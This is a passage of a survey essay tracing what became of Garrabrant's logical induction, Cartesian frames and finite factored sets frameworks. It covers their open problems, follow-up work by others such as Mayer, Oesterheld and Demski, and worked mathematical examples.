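Garrabrant and colleagues ended with four open questions, two of which matter directly for decisions. A decision-maker needs to spend its limited time on the statements that bear on its choice, but the algorithm cannot concentrate on a particular statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also needs to ask what would happen if it took an action that it will not take. For a deterministic program, "this program outputs B" is a false mathematical statement whenever the program outputs A. The algorithm's probability for that statement goes to zero in the limit, and nothing guarantees that probabilities conditional on it are sensible. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2015 that such questions are central to designing reliable decision procedures.

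The third question was how a reasoner invents a new theory and gives it credit for explaining old observations, as Einstein's theory explained the orbit of Mercury. Logical inductors try out every efficient pattern by brute force, which doesn't explain where good ideas come from. The last question was how to make logical induction efficient. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested choosing a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, finding approximate prices with standard methods such as gradient descent, and testing whether the result learned logical patterns in practice.

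They also left variations unexplored, such as traders that are faster or slower than the definition requires. In another variation, some of the "statements" could be pixels from a webcam, so that one market would learn about mathematics and the outside world together. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that how the algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent, so there may be a more principled account of individual updates.

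### Where the five went

Garrabrant wrote both papers with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, all then at MIRI. All five later worked mainly on other things. Garrabrant worked on Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, Soares worked on MIRI's 2017 research directions, and Taylor left MIRI. Critch, who also proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, moved to a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Benson-Tilsen eventually turned to human genetics.

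The framework was unusually well documented when they left. The 2016 paper is more than 120 pages long and includes full proofs. Its acknowledgments list 13 people who contributed comments and discussions, including Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Vanessa Kosoy, who all continued to work on the theory of agents. The bus factor for understanding logical induction was therefore well above one. The later literature is the best evidence of how many people intended to prove more about it.

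### Citing a framework and extending it

A paper can cite a framework as background, borrow an idea from it, or extend it, but only an extension counts as continuation. For example, a new theorem about how fast the prices of logical inductors converge would count, but a paper that only shares the idea of betting against limited opponents would not, because removing logical induction from it would cut only a few sentences from the introduction.

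Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer came closest to an extension with *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which concerns decisions. They consider an agent that faces a series of decision problems, where the rewards may depend on calculations it cannot finish or on other agents who predict what it will do. Efficient programs, which they call hypotheses, recommend options and promise rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that deliver the rewards they promise. They prove that such an agent learns to value a lottery on unpredictable digits at its average reward. For example, a lottery that pays $1 if a late digit of pi is a 7 is worth 10 cents to the agent, the same as its price in a logical inductor. They also prove a theorem about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play games against each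 other.

The theory's hypotheses resemble the traders in logical induction, since both are efficient programs that gain or lose influence depending on their results. Demski had discussed the 2016 work with its architect and later wrote with him, so he had the personal connection needed to continue it. But the theory has its own definition of rationality and doesn't need a market in mathematical statements. Nor does it explain how to direct a logical inductor's attention to the statements that matter. It is better described as a related theory that took up part of the question about decisions than as a continuation of the 2016 work.

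More recently, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) takes up a similar question about efficiency, using limited traders to test and train language models. A trader may combine up to k logically related statements, and the measure is the profit it can guarantee per unit staked. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 70% and its negation 50%. A trader that sells half a share of each collects 60 cents and owes 50 cents whichever is true, so it gains 10 cents.

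Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Traders could guarantee profits of up to 15 cents per dollar by exploiting differences in a model's answers between formats of the same question or between statements and their negations. Training a model against such a trader cut the profit available from negations by a factor of about 100. In half of the runs, though, the model did this by giving uninformative answers, and preventing that required adding a calibration reward to the training objective.

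This resembles the experiment Garrabrant and colleagues had proposed, with a narrow subject, simple traders and gradient descent. Dragonevskiy names logical induction as a forerunner and uses its intuition, but the traders make single bets whose possible outcomes are known in advance. The theory has no deductive process that grows day by day and no wealth that builds up without limit. Its theorems would hold without logical induction, so it is a case of borrowing.

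### A rival for statements that nothing settles

An ordinary bet needs some event to settle it. "Bob will die" will be settled if it is true, and "Bob is immortal" will be settled if it is false, but many mathematical statements may never be settled in either case. One example is a statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, P(x, y) holds", because checking a single x may take forever and there are infinitely many to try.

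Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, turn such bets into a game. The holder of a share in "there is an x with property P" may exchange it for a share in "at least one of these numbers has property P", choosing any finite list of numbers. If the share is in "every x has property P", the opponent chooses the list, and the holder must accept a share in "all of these numbers have property P". Each move removes one "there is" or "every", until only a calculation is left. The price of a share is what traders would pay to play the game.

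They restate logical induction compactly and call it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. But they argue that it ignores the structure of "there is" and "for every", so it doesn't connect the probability of a general statement to those of its instances as probability theory would. They also argue that it depends on a particular set of axioms, with no account of why anyone should trust them, and that it is hard to apply outside formal logic. They present their own market as an alternative to logical induction rather than an extension of it.

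Part of the first criticism applies to any computable method, because none can both be consistent in the limit and approach certainty in every general law as instances of that law accumulate. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept a different drawback, which is that traders in their market, unlike those in an ordinary prediction market, do not always have a reason to bet a statement's price up to their own probability for it.

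### Why the limit is not a logical inductor

A logical inductor's prices converge, but the limiting prices, repeated every day, do not form a logical inductor, because a market must be computable and the limiting prices are not.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computer can calculate a function that gives probability 1 to everything provable in arithmetic and, when two statements provably exclude each other, gives "one or the other" the sum of their probabilities. The limiting prices of a logical inductor for arithmetic have both properties, so no computer can calculate them. If a computer could calculate such a function, it could go through all statements in order, accepting either each statement or its negation so that everything accepted so far kept a positive probability. This would produce a complete and consistent list of answers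 to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies no computer can do.

Defenders of logical induction can reply that the criterion describes reasoning in progress. Garrabrant and colleagues say that refining beliefs about mathematics can never be finished, and they use the limit only to describe what the prices converge to. The proof that a logical inductor exists does not require anyone to reach that limit.

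An argument by Mercier and colleagues complicates this reply. They show that a computer can approach a suitable probability function step by step, and that no better result is possible for functions of this kind. They still find this unsatisfying, because at no step does anyone know how close the current value is to the final one. Logical inductors have the same weakness. Their theorems about patterns apply to prices on finite days, not only in the limit, but no one knows from which day the prices become reliable.

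Ten years after the 2016 logical induction framework, Mercier and colleagues, a nearby group, worked on almost the same question without using or citing it. They end by asking how to define a computable probability function that "learns *logically*", and suggest looking for a middle ground between knowing every theorem and ignoring logic altogether. Logical induction is one such middle ground, though it uses a sequence of computable price lists instead of a single function.

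### Completed, continued or dormant

Whether logical induction counts as completed depends on how broadly one reads its question. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a principled way to assign probabilities to statements before deduction settles them. They gave a criterion, proved that a computable algorithm satisfies it, and derived most of the properties that earlier researchers had asked for. If the question was only how to assign those probabilities, their main theorem answered it in 2016. But they called their work a "partial solution", and the hardest parts of a broader theory of how limited agents should think and act are among the open questions.

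The main evidence that research on logical induction continued is the 2023 theory of rational decisions, which involves people connected to the original research and addresses a related problem. It fails the stricter test because its results can be understood without logical inductors. The 2024 market is a competing approach, and the 2026 work on language models borrows an idea from logical induction. Citation counts would therefore overstate how active research on the framework is.

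One could argue that this work is dormant because the open problems are on record and none of these later papers proves anything new about how to direct a logical inductor's attention, how it answers impossible suppositions, or how fast its prices converge. Formalizing the 2016 proofs, as planned, would help preserve them but would only check existing theorems, not produce new results.

The logical induction framework is complete, because its proofs are published. The research agenda around it is probably dormant, though a single recent theorem about logical inductors by someone still in touch with Garrabrant would show otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues have probably taken up part of the question about decisions in their own theory.

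## Cartesian frames and what followed them

Garrabrant's next framework after logical induction was a way to describe an agent without first deciding where it ends and the rest of the world begins. Standard models start with that boundary fixed and treat the agent as a lasting object that receives inputs and sends outputs. For an embedded agent, the boundary can be drawn in many places. Rohin Shah of DeepMind gave the example of a sports team in his Alignment Newsletter. The team is an agent facing its opponents, but each player can also be seen as an agent whose circumstances include the teammates.

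Garrabrant published the framework in late 2020 as a sequence of twelve posts on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. The opening post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, treats free choice as the basic ingredient. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts:

- a set A of options that the agent can choose from,
- a set E of environments, or ways that everything else could be, and
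- a function from A × E to W, which gives the world that results from each pair.

The definition doesn't include what the agent wants or will do. Several frames can share the same W, such as one for the team and one for each player.

### The umbrella and the rain

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a set of slides for a talk, gives the example of an agent that either carries an umbrella (u) or doesn't (n), in rain (r) or sun (s). In the matrix for this example, each row is an option, each column is an environment, and each entry is a world.

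| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

An event is a set of worlds, so "the agent has an umbrella" is {ur, us}. The agent can ensure an event if at least one row is entirely inside it, and can prevent the event if at least one row is entirely outside it. It controls an event if it can do both. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can also ensure "umbrella or rain", which is {ur, us, nr}, but it can't prevent this, because each row contains at least one of those worlds. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

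The definition of observing also depends on choice. An agent observes an event S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that produces the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it isn't. The agent above doesn't observe rain. To take an umbrella only when it rains, it would need a row with the entries ur and ns, which the table doesn't have.

If the agent can look out of the window before choosing, it gains two options:

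| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

Every combination of a rain entry and a sun entry now has its own row, so the agent observes rain. It also now controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

### Why no agent observes what it controls

The agent at the window still doesn't observe whether it has an umbrella, and adding more rows wouldn't help. To observe this, it would need an option that means "if I have an umbrella, do what 'no umbrella' does, and otherwise do what 'umbrella' does". Suppose it is raining. If this option led to a world with an umbrella, it would have to match the "no umbrella" row and produce nr, where the agent has no umbrella. If it led to a world without an umbrella, it would have to match the "umbrella" row and produce ur, where the agent has one.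 Both cases are contradictory, so the option can't exist.

The same argument applies to any event S and any column that contains some worlds in S and some outside it. If an agent observes S, each column must therefore be entirely in S or entirely outside it. But if the agent controls S, one row is entirely in S and another is entirely outside it, so every column contains both kinds of world. So if there is at least one environment, no event can be both observable and controllable. An event can be neither, like rain in the first table.

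These definitions give strange results in extreme cases. In another of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor may strike before the agent is born, which adds a column where every entry is the same world, m. The agent then controls nothing, because controlling an event requires one row entirely inside the event and another entirely outside it, and every row contains m. Yet the agent counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, even though it never exists in that world, because all its options have the same result there. For a similar reason, a bystander with only one option counts as observing everything.

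Garrabrant conceded that this is counterintuitive, but answered that "observe" here refers only to what an agent's choices can depend on. He also defined an operation, "assume", that removes environments from a frame. An agent that assumes there will be no meteor regains control over the umbrella.

### An existing structure with a new interpretation

Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, which mathematicians already knew about. A Chu space consists of two sets and a function that assigns a value to each pair of elements, one from each set. Garrabrant used a new name because thinking of the two sets as an agent and its environment leads to different questions.

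The older theory came with useful operations. Swapping the rows and columns of a table, for example, turns the environment into the agent. There is also a standard way to compare two frames, C and D. A map from C to D consists of a function g, which translates C's options into D's, and a function h, which translates D's environments into C's. The two translations must lead to the same world:

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, for every option a in C and every environment f in D,

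where · and ⋆ are the functions that give the resulting worlds in C and D. If such a map exists, D's agent is at least as strong as C's. There is a map from the first umbrella frame to the second, since both original rows are still there. There is no map back, because the first frame has no row that matches "umbrella only in rain".

Another operation, the product, builds the second frame from two smaller ones. One contains only the rain column and the other only the sun column, and each has two options. An agent in the product chooses one option for each kind of weather, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rows. Observing the weather is therefore the same as having a separate agent for each case. The sequence, *Cartesian Frames*, includes a post called "Eight Definitions of Observability".

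The connection to Chu spaces makes the theorems less dependent on Garrabrant, because someone who knows that mathematics could check or extend them without learning anything about alignment. But they couldn't learn from the theory of Chu spaces which questions about agents are worth asking, and that judgement is part of Garrabrant's agenda.

### How a frame represents time

A frame has no built-in notion of time, so Garrabrant tried to derive one from it. In his example, Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Yosef's frame has eight rows, because he has two choices for the first digit and four policies for the third (0, 1, copy Zoe or do the opposite). Zoe's digit isn't observable in this frame, since Yosef's first choice can't depend on it.

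To represent the moment after Yosef's first move, Garrabrant treated the first digit as part of the environment. The columns then give the first two digits, and the rows are the 16 ways the third digit can depend on them. In this new frame, Yosef can observe Zoe's digit but no longer controls the first digit. Garrabrant proved that, in general, as time passes in a frame, the set of events an agent controls never grows and the set it observes never shrinks.

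### What other people did with frames

Garrabrant tried to get others to take part. He held four discussion sessions while he was publishing the sequence, and a reader ran a study group. In the twelfth and final post, he wrote that it would probably be his last on frames for a while but that he would "really like to get more people working on it". He listed possible research directions, including *Category-theory-first approaches*. Garrabrant didn't consider himself especially proficient in category theory, the branch of mathematics that the maps and products above come from, and thought an expert could rewrite the whole framework and make it much better.

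One reader responded by describing how to see frames as a case of another formalism, "generalised models". Another tested Garrabrant's guess that acting later and describing the world in less detail both let an agent observe more for the same underlying reason. This reader sketched an argument that the two differ in at least one example.

Ramana Kumar went furthest, formalizing Cartesian frames in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs in higher-order logic. He mentioned this in the chat during Garrabrant's 2021 talk, published as the annotated transcript *Finite Factored Sets*. By then the frames work was public, and he was already formalizing the new framework Garrabrant was presenting.

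Formalizing frames in HOL raised a problem that the posts hadn't addressed. If agents can have infinitely many options, the collection of all frames over W is too large to be a set. Otherwise, every set of frames could serve as the options of a new frame, so there would be at least as many frames as sets of frames, which Cantor proved impossible. When a reader asked whether finite frames would be enough, Garrabrant replied that little would be lost, because he had mostly been imagining finite cases. His posts define frames for sets of any size, so this tacit knowledge came out only because someone asked.

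*Cartesian Frames*, a formal paper, followed in September 2021. Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild had rewritten the material for philosophers. The paper presents frames as tools for working with sets of acts, including how acts change between levels of description and how they combine when agents work together. It also discusses possible uses in decision theory and in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. The framework's bus factor for knowledge rose because two more people now understood it well enough to explain it, but rewriting the material for a new audience doesn't count as continuation.

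### Why Garrabrant moved on

By the time the paper appeared, Garrabrant had been presenting finite factored sets, a theory of time and causation, for four months. He explained the change in a June 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. He had wanted to derive time and other notions from something more basic, but he was "unsatisfied" when he finished the sequence. A frame takes its function from A × E to W as given, and he thought that function should be derived too. He was especially interested in why one can vary the agent's option and the environment independently, and trying to explain this led him to factored sets.

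Garrabrant had reacted to logical induction in much the same way. He told Filan that Demski took it more seriously than anyone else and was building on it, whereas he himself objected that it took time for granted and wanted to go back and work out what time is. He also said that he had mostly worked alone for the past year, which had suited him because he had sometimes made the mistake of averaging his views with those of the people around him.

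Garrabrant left Cartesian frames because he thought he had found a better starting point for the same questions, not because he had lost interest in them or lost his funding. This kind of departure is hard to prevent in a program that depends on one person, since the habit that led him to create the framework also led him to replace it.

He did not call the new framework a full replacement. In August 2021, he wrote that factored sets capture many of the benefits of frames and can describe time, which frames mostly fail to do. Mathematically, a factored set with two factors is in effect a frame that doesn't record which factor is the agent and which is the environment. In the AXRP interview, he said he hoped to transfer much of the work on frames to the new setting, which implies that he hadn't yet done so.

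A later post, *Boundaries vs Frames*, shows that Garrabrant still found the old vocabulary useful. He usually preferred to think in terms of frames (ways of splitting the possible states of the world into independent parts) rather than boundaries between objects. When Critch, his coauthor on logical induction, suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations", Garrabrant saw little benefit and said he cared more about building up factored sets. In the same post, he called the factored-sets view "wrong" in one respect, because it can't express the direction of entanglement, so he didn't regard it as final either.

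### Which questions the new framework took over

The last post on Cartesian frames listed what Garrabrant thought was unfinished, and his 2021 work on factored sets shows what happened to the main items.

| Question about frames | What happened to it in factored sets |
|---|---|
| How should the theory represent time? | It became the central subject. |
| How can the notion of observing be extended? | Garrabrant gave a new definition, based on independence. |
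| How can one agent be part of another? | He translated the definition, perhaps with some loss. |
| How do frames fit with logical uncertainty? | He took up a related question about causation between mathematical facts, but did not solve it. |
| What should an agent do, given its preferences? | His list of future directions has no direct counterpart. |
| How hard is it to compute whether a map exists between two frames? | The question is specific to frames and did not carry over. |

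The loss in the third row concerns direction. In the theory of frames, "C is a subagent of D" is a one-way relation, meaning roughly that C affects the world only through D, as a member of a tight team acts only through the team's official decisions. In factored sets, it means that once D's choice is known, C's choice gives no further information about the world. This remains true if C and the world trade places, which makes little sense for a team member. Garrabrant told Filan that "maybe there's something lossy there", and that he was more confused about how to define an agent in factored sets than he had been before.

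The question about preferences depends on the same missing information. One reader had hoped to use frames to distinguish goals about the world from goals about an agent's own inputs, such as wanting only to feel happy, which a machine that produces the feeling would satisfy. Stating that distinction requires knowing which side of the boundary is the agent. A two-factor factored set doesn't specify this, so anyone studying the question there would first have to add it.

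Cartesian frames have been superseded as a theory of time and largely as a theory of observation, but not as a theory of what agents want or of how agents contain one another. It is unclear whether those parts are dormant. Arb Research's 2025 survey doesn't include frames, but this is only weak evidence that they are.

Garrabrant's quick move from frames to factored sets probably made it harder for anyone else to continue the work on frames. He introduced factored sets about seven months after the first posts on frames, which is little time to learn a twelve-part theory and prove something new in it. After that, a newcomer who wanted to work with him had good reason to start with the newer framework. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* index includes posts by several other people, the latest from 2025.

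## Finite factored sets and what followed them

Finite factored sets are a framework for working out which of several variables comes earlier, using only the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Garrabrant introduced them in a May 2021 talk. In his slides, *Finite Factored Sets*, he said he personally found the subject about as exciting as logical induction. Other people have since proved more about this framework than about either of his earlier ones.

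### Starting without variables

Correlation between two variables doesn't show which causes the other, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl found that correlations among three or more sometimes do. He draws the variables as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and each graph implies that certain variables are independent. Suppose rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler are independent, but each is correlated with wet grass. In the simplest graph that fits, arrows run from rain and the sprinkler to wet grass, so the rain came before the wet grass.

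Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objected that this method needs more than statistics, because someone must first choose the variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may start with the wrong ones. He wanted to start with only a list of outcomes and their probabilities, and to consider every variable that could be defined on those outcomes. Four outcomes allow 15 variables, one for each way of sorting the outcomes into groups.

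Many of those variables determine one another, and Pearl's graphs represent such variables badly. For example, three variables might be the temperature in Celsius, the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and whether a pond freezes. Once the Celsius figure is known, the Fahrenheit figure adds no information about the pond, and vice versa. Pearl's method leaves out the arrow between two variables if knowing a third makes them independent. It therefore draws no arrow between either temperature and the pond, even though temperature affects whether the pond freezes.

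### Factors, histories and time

Suppose someone sends a one-bit message over a noisy line. X is the bit sent, Y is the bit received, and Z is 1 if the line flipped the bit and 0 if it didn't. So Z = X xor Y, which is 1 when exactly one of X and Y is 1. The four possible outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with X written first and Y second.

| Outcome | X (sent) | Y (received) | Z (flipped) | Probability |
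|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |

A partition sorts the outcomes into non-overlapping groups called parts. For example, X is the partition into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. A factorization is a collection of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that any choice of one part from each partition has exactly one outcome common to all the chosen parts. These partitions are the factors, and a finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization of it.

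X and Z form a factorization, because the bit sent and whether it was flipped together determine the outcome. X and Y also form one, as do Y and Z. The only other factorization has a single factor that puts each outcome in its own part. X, Y and Z together don't form a factorization, since no outcome has X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 1.

The number of factorizations depends on how the set's size factors into smaller numbers. A set of seven outcomes has only one, a set of eight has 1,681, and a set of 24 has more than four sextillion. Garrabrant was surprised to find this sequence missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and added it.

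Three definitions turn a factorization into a theory of time:

- The history of a partition A, written h(A), is the smallest set of factors that is enough to determine which part of A the outcome is in.
- A and B are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- A is before B if h(A) is contained in h(B), and strictly before B if h(B) also contains something more.

With X and Z as factors, the histories of X and Z are h(X) = {X} and h(Z) = {Z}. The history of Y is h(Y) = {X, Z}, because determining the received bit requires both the sent bit and whether the line flipped it. X and Z are therefore both strictly before Y. They are orthogonal, and neither is before the other. But with X and Y as factors, h(Y) = {Y}, and X is no longer before Y. The order depends on the factorization, so we must use the data to rule out the wrong factorizations.

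### The fundamental theorem

New information can tie independent factors together. For example, someone who knows that the received bit was 0 can work out from the sent bit whether the line flipped it. To allow for this, Garrabrant defined the history of A given an event E as the smallest set of factors that determines A within E and that E does not tie to the other factors. The second condition means that combining the values of the factors in the set from one outcome in E with the values of all the other factors from another outcome in E must always produce an outcome in E.

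Let E be the event that Y = 0, which contains the outcomes 00 and 10. Taking X from 00 and Z from 10 gives X = 0 and Z = 1, which is the outcome 01. Y = 1 in that outcome, so it is outside E. Neither factor meets the conditions alone, so the histories of X and Z given E are both {X, Z}.

A and B are orthogonal given C if, for every part of C, their histories given that part have no factor in common. X and Z are orthogonal, but they aren't orthogonal given Y. Likewise, the rain and the sprinkler are orthogonal, but not given whether the grass is wet, because someone who sees wet grass and learns that it didn't rain will suspect the sprinkler.

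The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects these definitions to probability. A and B are orthogonal given C if and only if

P(a ∩ c) · P(b ∩ c) = P(a ∩ b ∩ c) · P(c)

for all parts a of A, b of B and c of C, in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The equation is the usual definition of conditional independence, rearranged to avoid dividing by zero.

The proof treats the probability of each event as a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' parts. For example, P(Y = 0) is P(X = 0) · P(Z = 0) + P(X = 1) · P(Z = 1). If the equation holds for every such distribution, both sides must be the same polynomial. A polynomial breaks down into irreducible pieces in only one way, just as a whole number breaks down into primes. Comparing the pieces shows that the two histories have nothing in common.

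### Which bit came first?

Now suppose an observer knows the four probabilities in the table but nothing about the message or the noisy line. X is 1 with probability 0.40, Z is 1 with probability 0.10, and both are 1 with probability 0.04, the product of the two, so X and Z are independent. X and Y are dependent, since both are 1 with probability 0.36 and the product of their separate probabilities is 0.168.

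The observer assumes that the independence of X and Z is no accident, so that X and Z are orthogonal in whatever factored set underlies the data. That set may include hidden details, so the observer can't assume that its factors are X and Z themselves. Garrabrant's argument works for any such set:

1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z).
2. X and Z are orthogonal, so no factor in h(X) is in h(Z). All of h(X) is therefore in h(Y).
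3. By the same argument with X and Z exchanged, all of h(Z) is in h(Y).
4. Z varies, so h(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X).

So h(X) is a strict subset of h(Y), which means X comes before Y. We cannot tell the order from a causal graph with only X and Y, because an arrow in either direction fits the probabilities equally well. Garrabrant can infer it because he also considers Z, which the observer can define from the same data.

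The result can be reached without giving up Pearl's approach entirely. Matthias Mayer, who later did much of the work on the framework, restated the example in terms of structural causal models, which are causal graphs with an equation for each variable. If the independence of X and Z follows from such a model's structure and not from particular numbers, X is always an ancestor of Y in its graph.

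### When the inference fails

The argument is weak because it assumes that the independence is not a coincidence. Suppose the line flips exactly half of all bits. The received bit then carries no information about the sent one, so X is independent of Y as well as of Z. The argument above still implies that h(X) is contained in h(Y), but the independence of X and Y now requires the two histories to share no factors. Both can be true only if h(X) is empty, which would mean that X never varies. X does vary, so no factored set fits, and the observer has to treat at least one of the two independences as a coincidence without knowing which.

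If all four outcomes have probability one quarter, X, Y and Z are pairwise independent, and nothing distinguishes them. Garrabrant had hoped to apply such methods to the probabilities from his earlier work on logical induction, to find out which mathematical facts depend on which others. But two unpredictable yes-or-no questions produce roughly this uniform distribution, and he expected it to come up many times in logical induction.

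Selection can also mislead the observer, because a filter that hides some outcomes may create independences in the remaining data that weren't there before. Garrabrant suggested allowing for such filters in the definition, which would weaken the conclusions. A more ordinary problem is that a finite sample never shows that two variables are exactly independent.

Even a correct inference is about dependence, which can differ from the order in which events happen. If someone writes down the sent bit an hour after the message arrives, the note has the same history as X, so by definition it comes before Y. Garrabrant accepted a broader reading in which "earlier" can mean "more basic". He gave the example of a symbol that is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. One could instead describe it by its number and by whether it is "bleen", meaning blue and 0 or green and 1. Number and color are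 the simpler concepts, and the theory can represent this by placing both before bleen.

### What happened to the open problems

The 2021 paper ends with a long list of research directions, grouped under inference, infinity and embedded agency. Garrabrant warned that some would very likely be dead ends.

Garrabrant didn't know whether a computer could always decide if a particular order follows from a list of independences and dependences. A computer can show that the order doesn't follow by finding a factored set that fits the list but has a different order. But the underlying set can be larger than the set of visible outcomes. In a three-bit example with eight outcomes, he used a factored set with 12 elements. Without a limit on the size, there is no point at which an unsuccessful search can stop and rule out such a set.

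Mayer solved this problem in his bachelor's thesis by proving that the inference is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer (Mayer, 2023, *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*). He also rebuilt the framework. Garrabrant starts with a set and splits it into factors, whereas Mayer starts with the factors and multiplies them to get the set. Variables then become ordinary functions instead of partitions, which Mayer considered more natural and hoped would help others do further work.

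The thesis also connects the framework to Pearl's. Mayer showed how to turn any causal graph into his kind of factored set, and proved that conditional orthogonality in that set matches d-separation, Pearl's rule for reading conditional independences off a graph. He also defined interventions, in which someone directly sets the value of a variable, and proved that they give the same probabilities as in Pearl's theory.

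A decidable problem can still take far too long to solve. Garrabrant had asked separately for a fast method. Mayer wrote in a comment that he would probably work on that next, but his later posts are about infinite sets.

With infinitely many factors, a partition may have no history. Suppose the factors are an infinite series of coin tosses, and the partition separates outcomes with finitely many heads from those with infinitely many. The answer doesn't depend on any finite number of tosses, because the rest always determine it, so there is no smallest set of tosses that determines the answer.

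*Countably Factored Spaces*, a follow-up post, avoids the difficulty by excluding such partitions. It allows an infinite list of factors but only partitions that meet a condition from topology, the study of closeness and continuity. History, orthogonality and time then work almost exactly as before. The author proves only one direction of the fundamental theorem, from orthogonality to independence, and invites readers to try the other.

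According to the same post, Daniel Filan had independently extended all the 2021 results to countable sets, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. His version allows only finitely many factors, but it includes the whole fundamental theorem. He also found it hard to prove the direction of the theorem missing from the other version, and a researcher who posts as TurnTrout contributed several essential pieces of the proof.

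Mayer then turned to larger sets, such as the real numbers. He argued that the world is probably infinite in some respects, and that a good theory should still guarantee roughly correct conclusions given enough data. In October 2023 he posted a counterexample and, three days later, a definition of history for these sets. The following month, *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* (Mayer, 2023) proved that two events are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. The result holds for any finite number of factors but does not cover conditioning.

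Mayer included conditioning in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, from December 2024. In that paper, a variable's history can differ between outcomes, and two variables share no history exactly when the independence of the factors alone guarantees that they are conditionally independent. Garrabrant conjectured in 2021 that the full theorem holds for any set with finitely many factors, and Mayer's results go a long way toward confirming this.

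The work on embedded agency was the part closest to Garrabrant's reason for building the framework, and the fewest people have continued it. He proposed a new definition of observation to replace the one from Cartesian frames. An agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, given that the event doesn't happen, also orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the event will happen, because its choice makes no difference otherwise.

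Garrabrant tested this definition of observation on two puzzles from decision theory. In one, an agent can see what is in a box, but a predictor has filled the box based on its prediction of the agent's choice. The agent doesn't observe the contents under Garrabrant's definition, since they depend on its choice. In the other, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for money, and on heads it pays the agent a large prize, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails doesn't observe the result in Garrabrant's sense, because its choice also affects what it would have received on heads.

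He also used the framework to explain why some "what if" questions have no clear answer. Suppose the message was 0 and arrived as 0. The question "What if the sent bit had been 1?" has a clear answer, because if X changes and Z stays the same, the received bit becomes 1 too. But "What if the received bit had been 1?" has two answers, since either the sender chose differently or the line flipped the bit. Garrabrant called a variable "counterfactable" if its value fixes the value of every factor in its history. X meets this condition, but Y doesn't. The ambiguity about Y doesn't matter to someone who cares only about features of the world that are the same under both answers.

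Garrabrant returned to this idea in his November 2022 post "Counterfactability", according to LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* index. The question matters to his wider program because logical induction had left open what an agent should expect from an action it will not take.

| Open problem in 2021 | Who took it up | Result | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the inference of order decidable? | Mayer | Yes | Bachelor's thesis, with a summary on LessWrong (2023) |
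| Is there a fast method? | Mayer planned to | None known | – |
| Inferring order without any independences | Nobody known | None known | – |
| Countable sets, finitely many factors | Filan, with TurnTrout's help | All the 2021 results carry over | Reported in another person's post |
| Infinitely many factors | *Countably Factored Spaces* | Everything except one direction of the theorem | Forum post |
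| Larger sets, finitely many factors | Mayer | Theorem without conditioning, then with it | Forum posts (2023), then a paper (2024) |
| Continuous time and physics | Nobody known | None known | – |
| Counterfactuals | Garrabrant | A longer account of his 2021 idea | Forum post (2022) |
| Causation between mathematical facts | Nobody known | The uniform distribution is still an obstacle | – |
| Links between levels of description | Garrabrant, Mayer and four others | Factored space models | Preprint (2024) |

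People made progress mostly on problems that a mathematician could work on without an opinion about agents. "Is this decidable?" has a definite answer, and so does a conjecture about sets with finitely many factors. To make progress on observation or causal loops, someone must first decide what a good answer would look like, and Garrabrant is the only person in the table who took up a problem of that kind on his own. There are exceptions, such as the request for a fast method, which was fairly precise but which nobody finished.

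### From an illustrated guide to a joint paper

At first, few people besides Garrabrant explained the framework. Kehrenberg (2022) said he wrote *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* because of the lack of secondary literature. He translated standard examples, which he already understood in Pearl's terms, into factored sets. He warned that this did not use the framework's more exciting properties, but it gave readers who knew causal graphs a place to start.

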